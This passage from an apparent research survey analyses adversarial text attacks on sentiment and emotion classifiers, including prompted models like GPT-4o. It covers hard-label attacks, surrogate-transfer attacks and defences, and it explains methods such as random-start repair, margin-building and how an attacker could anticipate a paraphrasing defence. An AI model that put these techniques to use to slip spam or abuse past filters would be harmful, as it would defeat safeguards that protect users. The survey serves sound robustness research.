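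Yes-or-no answers don't show how suspicious a reader is, so Tonni, Faustini and Dras collected about 3,000 graded ratings of MR sentences for *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025). The scale ran from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the sentence without alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). They compared three word attacks with the character attack by Pruthi and colleagues, which they allowed to misspell up to half the words.

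| Sentences | Mean suspicion | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 2.05 | 17% |
| Genetic attack | 2.23 | 21% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% |
| Character attack | 2.55 | 30% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% |

All the average ratings are on the human side of the scale. Readers were not significantly more suspicious of texts edited by the genetic attack or TextFooler than of the originals, though both differences came close to significance. They were significantly more suspicious of texts edited by the character attack and BAE, which did not differ significantly from each other. Dyrmishi and colleagues left character attacks out of their survey because they considered them easy for people to detect, but here readers were about as suspicious of BAE's real words as of misspellings, perhaps because a misspelling can look like a human mistake.

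Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey suspected TextFooler more often than BAE, while those in Tonni and colleagues' survey suspected BAE more. Tonni and colleagues have no explanation for the difference. The evenly spread edit sizes in the earlier survey may have contributed, and individual judgements are also unreliable. Of the 315 sentences rated by three people, all three agreed on only 43. Telling readers that most of the sentences had been altered made them slightly more suspicious but did not change the order of the attacks.

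These differences do not show up in automatic scores. On MeaningBERT, a model that rates how well a text preserves meaning, the four attacks averaged between 0.875 and 0.878. Among the 11 automatic measures that Tonni and colleagues tried, the strongest correlation with suspicion was only −0.14. A predictor trained on the ratings reached 0.52. Tonni and colleagues used it as an extra filter for TextFooler on 23 particularly suspicious sentences, and readers preferred the filtered version of 18 of them. The filter measures only how human a text looks, so the sentiment would need a separate check.

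### Does odd text count?

Some researchers reply that attacks should not have to meet this standard of naturalness. Tonni and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Yangyi Chen and others, *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, which argues that realistic attackers often do not need their text to sound natural. Someone trying to get an insult past a content filter only needs the target to understand it, and a spammer does not need perfect grammar if the recipient still understands the offer. Morris and colleagues give the example of an illegally shared PDF whose readers know that someone has altered it and do not mind.

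A classifier that labels a clumsy but plainly hostile review "positive" is still wrong, and real users write clumsy reviews too. Hauser and colleagues see the attacks mainly as feeding poor data to the model, but their defence suggests that the weakness is real and can be reduced. They trained BERT on extra copies of its training texts with important words randomly replaced by near neighbours. TextFooler's success rate on Yelp then fell from 90.5% to 29.8%, while accuracy on clean text hardly changed.

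This reply answers the complaint about odd text, but it does not justify an edit that reverses the sentiment, because the classifier has then made no error. An edit that destroys the offer is also useless to the spammer. Xu and colleagues found that most of the attacks they tested often produced unnatural language and text that no longer fit its original label.

Which standard is right depends on what the text is for.

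| Purpose | What must survive the edit | Must the text look natural? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a classifier makes errors | The correct label | No, if readers can still tell the label |
| Estimating errors on ordinary writing | The correct label | Yes |
| Getting spam or abuse past a filter | The message | No, if the recipient understands it |
| Planting fake reviews or phishing emails | The message | Yes, or readers will distrust it |
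| Making training data | The correct label | Preferably |
| Claiming to have paraphrased a text | The whole meaning | Yes |

Wrong labels in training data directly harm a classifier, and Zang and colleagues got their best results with manually checked examples. Quality alone may not make a classifier harder to attack, though. Morris and colleagues added either 7,382 TextFooler examples or 825 TF-adj examples to MR's training set. The TextFooler examples lowered accuracy on clean text and the TF-adj examples raised it slightly, but neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack.

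### The missing labels for SST-5 and Emotion

None of these studies collected human labels for attacked texts from SST-5 or Emotion, and their sentiment data all had two classes. It is therefore unknown what share of successful attacks on SST-5 and Emotion are valid.

Counting only successful edits that keep a text's label could change the ranking. In Wang and colleagues' capped test on SST-5 with DistilBERT, PSO succeeded on 45.1% of sentences, BAE on 42.7% and TextBugger on 30.4%. If PSO and BAE kept the label as often as in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, and TextBugger as often as in its creators' user study, where readers gave 94.9% of edited texts the expected label, the valid success rates would be about 29%, 24% and 29%. TextBugger would then match PSO. This is only an illustration, because the label-keeping rates come from two-class tasks and, for TextBugger, from much longer texts.

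Readers would probably give an edited sentence the same label as the original less often on SST-5 than on two-class data, because a mild edit can change the grade. They would also disagree more about the unedited sentences, so a study would need to have separate groups grade the two versions and compare the results. For Emotion, the label readers give the edited message should be compared with the label readers give the original, not the one taken from its hashtag.

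## When the classifier returns only a label

Many services return only a label, without probabilities. Each family of attacks then loses the measurement that guides its search. In the "charming journey" example, every single-word deletion leaves the label at "positive", so a greedy attack can't rank the words. It also can't tell which of fifty candidate synonyms or misspellings came closest to changing the label.

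Particle swarm search depends on identifying the best edited sentence so far. In the generation worked through earlier, the three particles first scored 0.38, 0.15 and 0.24 for "negative". If the classifier returns only a label, all three count equally as failures, and the search has no basis for copying one rather than another. HotFlip and FD can't run on such a service at all, because they need the model's gradients.

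When the classifier returns only a label, attackers have two main options. They can start from an edited text that already gets the wrong label and make it closer to the original while keeping that label, or they can search for edits on a surrogate model and hope that those edits also fool the target.

### Repairing a text that already fools the classifier

The attack in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) first replaces random words with synonyms until the label changes, which usually damages the text badly. It then restores original words wherever the label stays wrong without the substitution. Finally, a genetic search looks for better synonyms for the words that are still changed.

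This reverses the roles of the score and the constraint. If τ is the smallest similarity allowed, the two searches are

score-based: minimise F_Y(x′), subject to sim(x, x′) ≥ τ

hard-label: maximise sim(x, x′), subject to label(x′) ≠ label(x)

The attacker can compute the similarity without the victim, so it queries the victim only to check whether the label is still wrong. The table applies the repair step to the "charming journey" example, using the invented probabilities from the swarm example and assuming that "frequently" and "trip" have no effect.

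| Text sent to the classifier | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| it's a quaint and frequently stirring trip | negative | Starting point |
| it's a quaint and frequently stirring journey | negative | "journey" goes back |
| it's a quaint and often stirring journey | negative | "often" goes back |
| it's a quaint and often affecting journey | positive | "stirring" must stay |
| it's a charming and often stirring journey | positive | "quaint" must stay |

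The attack ends with "quaint" and "stirring", the pair that the greedy search missed. The attack could find this pair because both words were already in the text when it began.

The attack lowered BERT's accuracy on MR film-review sentences from 86.0% to 7.4% and changed 10.7% of the words. TextFooler, which uses the classifier's probabilities, lowered it to 11.5% and changed 16.7%. On IMDB, the attack lowered accuracy to 1.1% and changed 3.1% of the words, both lower than TextFooler's figures.

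The attack by Maheshwary and colleagues did better with less information partly because it had fewer restrictions. It kept improving each text for up to 100 generations with no query budget, whereas TextFooler stops when the label flips. It also tried to increase similarity to the original text but did not require a minimum level for success. Its mean similarity on MR was 0.67, below the minimum of 0.8 that BAE and TextBugger require.

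Most of the reduction in changed words came from restoring the original words. On IMDB, the random start had changed 20.1% of the words. Restoration alone cut this to 6.0%, and adding the genetic search cut it to 3.1%.

### Getting a lighter edit from fewer queries

Later attacks keep the random start but try to repair the text with fewer queries. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recalculates which word to restore next after every restoration, since each one changes how much the others matter. For the words that must stay changed, it samples a few synonyms and uses word vectors to estimate which direction would bring the sentence closer to the original, so it can skip most of the synonym list.

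With 1,000 queries per text, HQA-Attack changed 11.0% of the words in AG News texts that fooled BERT, while the older genetic attack changed 17.8%. Success rates can't be used to compare the two because both use the same random start, which determines whether the label flips. Liu and colleagues also attacked Google's commercial sentiment service on 100 MR sentences. With 350 queries per sentence, HQA-Attack changed 7.1% of the words and kept a similarity of 0.82.

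*LBA*, published in July 2026, replaces this step-by-step repair with random sampling. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, argue that earlier attacks lock in each restored word and so lose combinations that might have worked better. Their attack repeatedly proposes a new synonym for one of the words changed at the start. It accepts the proposal with a probability that depends mainly on the ratio of two values of

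π(x′) = A(x′) · Q(x′, x)

one for the proposed text and one for the current text. A is high if changes at that position have often gone along with a wrong label earlier in the attack. Q combines similarity, the number of changed words, grammar and fluency. The attacker can calculate both without the victim, so a rejected proposal costs no query.

The table shows the percentage of words changed in attacks on BERT. TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, two other hard-label methods, estimate a gradient from changes in the label. All five attacks have the same success rate in each column because they share a starting method.

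| Attack | MR, 50 queries | MR, 150 queries | IMDB, 400 queries | IMDB, 1,000 queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Genetic repair | 31.0 | 24.1 | 22.9 | 18.8 |
| TextHoaxer | 21.6 | 15.8 | 14.1 | 8.8 |
| LeapAttack | 23.6 | 14.7 | 19.9 | 9.3 |
| HQA-Attack | 25.2 | 14.4 | 17.9 | 10.1 |
| LBA | 14.0 | 12.1 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Success rate of all five | 90.7 | 94.6 | 87.3 | 93.3 |

LBA's lead is largest when few queries are allowed or texts are long. On MR with 150 queries, LBA is only about two points ahead of HQA-Attack.

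TextFooler succeeded on only 13.7% of MR sentences with 50 queries, and 73.2% with 150, even though Guo and colleagues gave it access to the classifier's probabilities. A random start skips the word ranking that uses up much of TextFooler's query limit, and it often flips the label within a few queries, but it changes more of the text.

This drawback is visible when people read the altered texts. In a test with 50 texts from each dataset and a medium query budget, ten volunteers gave the original label to 70.4% of LBA's MR texts and 90.6% of its IMDB texts. Multiplying these shares by LBA's success rates gives valid success rates of about 66% and 80%. In the same test, 65.2% of HQA-Attack's MR texts kept their label, compared with 87.4% in Liu and colleagues' own test with 1,000 queries. The extra queries may have allowed a better repair, though the readers and texts also differed.

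### Searching on a surrogate

Attackers can read probabilities, compute gradients and make unlimited queries on a surrogate model, so the classic attacks work again. But the edited text then has to fool the target classifier, which is a different model.

In Maheshwary and colleagues' results, how well attacks transferred between models varied by dataset. A convolutional network's accuracy fell only from 89.2% on clean IMDB reviews to 85.0% on reviews edited to fool BERT. Transfer worked better on the short sentence pairs of SNLI, where one network's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 53.0%. Transfer was likely poor on IMDB because the repair step removes every change that isn't needed to fool BERT, which leaves the text just past BERT's decision boundary and possibly not past another model's.

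Surrogate attacks therefore need edits with some margin. SEP-Attack gets this margin by first replacing more words than its limit allows. The three attacks by Wang and colleagues each get it differently, but all train their surrogates on clusters of texts with similar vectors. Wang and colleagues assume that an edit that pushes a text out of a broad group, such as "positive", will also push it out of a narrower class, such as "joy".

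| Attack | What the surrogate learns from | Source of edits | How it adds a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDBA | The texts alone, with no victim labels | BAE, FD, HotFlip, PSO and TextBugger | Favours edits that greatly lower a surrogate's confidence |
| CEMA | 100 texts and the victim's outputs | HotFlip, FD and TextBugger | Chooses the edit that fools the most surrogates |
| TDOA | 50 texts and the victim's labels | Synonym replacement | Pushes the text towards the most distant cluster |

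VDBA, by Wang and colleagues, splits the texts into two clusters and trains a surrogate classifier to tell them apart, then splits each cluster again to train more surrogates. It runs each of the five older attacks on every surrogate and selects one of the resulting texts.

The two clusters may not correspond to sentiment, since texts can also resemble each other in topic or style. The surrogates may matter less than the edits, because VDBA still changed DistilBERT's label for 45.3% of SST-5 sentences when it had only five texts to cluster, compared with 52.1% when it had all 2,210.

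Wang and colleagues designed CEMA to disrupt several tasks, such as classification and translation, with one edit. They join each text's vector to the vectors of the victim's outputs before clustering, so that the groups reflect the victim's behavior as well as the text's content.

TDOA is for models that may answer outside the list of labels, for example with "happy" instead of "joy". It returns to the greedy recipe, except that it ranks words by how much deleting them raises the surrogate's probability for the most distant cluster. When Wang and colleagues removed this target, average success on prompted language models fell from 45.5% to 37.1%. When they used Claude as the surrogate to attack two GPT models, success fell by about 23 points. The attack may have lost its ranking again because Claude gives no class probabilities, although a surrogate closer in kind to the victim should otherwise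 have helped.

*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) generates new text instead of making individual edits. A surrogate model guides the language model GPT-2 as it rewrites the second half of each text, and the attacker submits the result once. The attack succeeded on 54.6% of texts in one dataset of sensitive information but on 0.7% of Enron emails in a spam test. With a limit of ten queries, TextFooler and PWWS succeeded on at most 0.2% of the texts in any of the eight datasets. However, replacing half a text can easily change its correct label, so human readers need to check Q-FAKER's success rates even more than those of word substitution.

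### Language models prompted to classify

A language model can act as a classifier when prompted with a text and a list of labels. Wang and colleagues tested all three attacks on this kind of classifier, using SST-5 and Emotion. The table shows the percentage of labels changed. CT-GAT, from the earlier comparison, uses a trained text generator. "Random deletion" removes the last letter from a random 40% of the words.

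| Model | Attack | Emotion | SST-5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | CT-GAT | 16.2 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4o | VDBA | 27.7 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4o | Random deletion | 14.2 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | CEMA | 32.1 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o | HQA-Attack | 32.4 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4o | CE Attack | 58.0 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | TDOA, one try | 40.8 | 32.0 |
| GPT-4o | TDOA, five tries | 63.7 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | CE Attack | 60.3 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | TDOA, one try | 50.3 | 50.8 |
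| GPT-4.1 | TDOA, five tries | 75.2 | 80.7 |
| Claude 3.5 | Random deletion | 17.7 | 16.3 |
| Claude 3.5 | CEMA | 36.8 | 37.1 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. The rates therefore don't show how well the attacks would work on current models.

CE (confidence elicitation) Attack asks the model how confident it is, which gives the attacker a rough score to guide the search. It used 12 to 17 queries per text and did far better than HQA-Attack, which averaged about seven queries. The comparison is a poor test of HQA-Attack, which originally had hundreds of queries to repair its random start. The GPT-4.1 results are also unusable, because the paper gives the same success rate, similarity and query count for Emotion and SST-5.

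CEMA's results come from a harder prompt, which asked for French and Chinese translations as well as a label. The three papers used different prompts, so small differences between their rows mean little.

Guo and colleagues also attacked language models doing two-class sentiment classification. With 50 queries per MR sentence, the hard-label attacks succeeded on 89.6% of sentences against Llama 2, 96.6% against Vicuna and 71.7% against a model they call GPT-4o. LBA changed 14.9%, 11.4% and 19.8% of the words, respectively. The version name they give for GPT-4o belongs to a text-to-speech system, so it is unclear which model they tested.

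Guo and colleagues also used GPT-4o to check whether edits had kept a text's meaning. It correctly labelled 91.5% of the original MR sentences but only 66.2% of those that LBA had edited to fool BERT. They treat a wrong label here as a sign that the meaning may have changed, but in the attack on GPT-4o they count it as a success. Only human readers can determine whether an edit changed the meaning or made the model misclassify a text whose meaning was intact.

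### Answers that change without an attack

A fine-tuned classifier such as BERT normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same text. A prompted language model usually picks its words partly at random, so its label can change even if nobody has edited the text. If it gives label k with probability p_k, two runs on the same text disagree with probability

d = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_m²)

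where m is the number of possible labels. Suppose a model labels a review "positive" 60% of the time and "very positive" 40% of the time. Two runs then disagree 48% of the time, and an edit with no effect at all would appear to succeed on nearly half of its attempts. Reviews that fall between two neighbouring grades should be common in SST-5.

An evaluation should therefore send the unedited texts twice and subtract the share of labels that change between those runs from the share that change under attack. If an attack changes 32% of labels and a second run of the unedited texts changes 10%, the attack accounts for about 22 percentage points. That is 22/90, or 24%, of the texts that would otherwise have kept their label.

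Repeated attempts make the problem worse. TDOA with five tries succeeds if any one of its five texts gets a new label. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of differing from the first, five harmless edits would produce at least one false success 41% of the time. In a search with 50 queries, a 2% chance per query would produce a false success on 64% of texts. The control should get as many tries as the attack, and the evaluator should send the final text several times to see whether the wrong label persists.

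None of the three papers by Wang and colleagues reports such a control, so the gaps between attacks are better evidence than the success rates themselves. Random deletion in the CEMA paper comes closest to a control, since its 14% to 18% success rate includes natural variation as well as the effect of the missing letters. CEMA scored 18 to 23 points higher. VDBA beat CT-GAT by 11 to 15 points on GPT-4o, and natural variation should affect both attacks about equally if each had one attempt.

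TDOA has no comparable baseline. It changed more of GPT-4.1's labels than GPT-4o's, but this could mean that GPT-4.1 was easier to fool or that its answers varied more. TDOA also counts any different answer as a success, even a switch from "joy" to "happy". Guo and colleagues ran Llama 2 and Vicuna at a low temperature, a setting that makes answers less random but doesn't remove all variation.

### Paraphrasing the text first

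A defender can have a language model paraphrase each text before classifying it. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning but may replace the unusual synonym or misspelling that the attack depends on. Wang and colleagues tested this defence against one-try TDOA, using GPT-4o to paraphrase. They also tested a "self-reminder", which adds a warning to the classifier's prompt that the text may be adversarial. The table gives success rates in per cent.

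| Model | Texts | No defence | Self-reminder | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | Emotion | 40.8 | 34.0 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o | SST-5 | 32.0 | 28.5 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Emotion | 50.3 | 45.6 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | SST-5 | 50.8 | 46.6 | 44.3 |

Paraphrasing worked better than the warning in all four cases. It cut attack success on Emotion by 14 to 19 points but on SST-5 by only about six. One possible reason is that a paraphrase can move a review by one grade, for instance by turning "good" into "very good", and so add new label changes while removing others.

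To measure this, an evaluator would have to paraphrase the unedited texts too and count how often their labels change. The same test would show how much the defence reduces accuracy on ordinary messages. Without this test, the remaining 21% to 44% could include successful attacks, shifts caused by the paraphraser and the model's natural variation. It could also include edits that changed the text's meaning, since a faithful paraphrase would keep the new meaning.

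Wang and colleagues tested CEMA against fine-tuned classifiers and translation systems with a language model placed in front to correct grammar and spelling. This weakened the attack but didn't stop it. In both studies, the attacker prepared the texts without accounting for the rewriting step. An attacker who expected it could put a similar rewriter in front of the surrogate and keep only the edits that survive, much as Pruthi and colleagues' attacker searched for misspellings that got past the spelling corrector.
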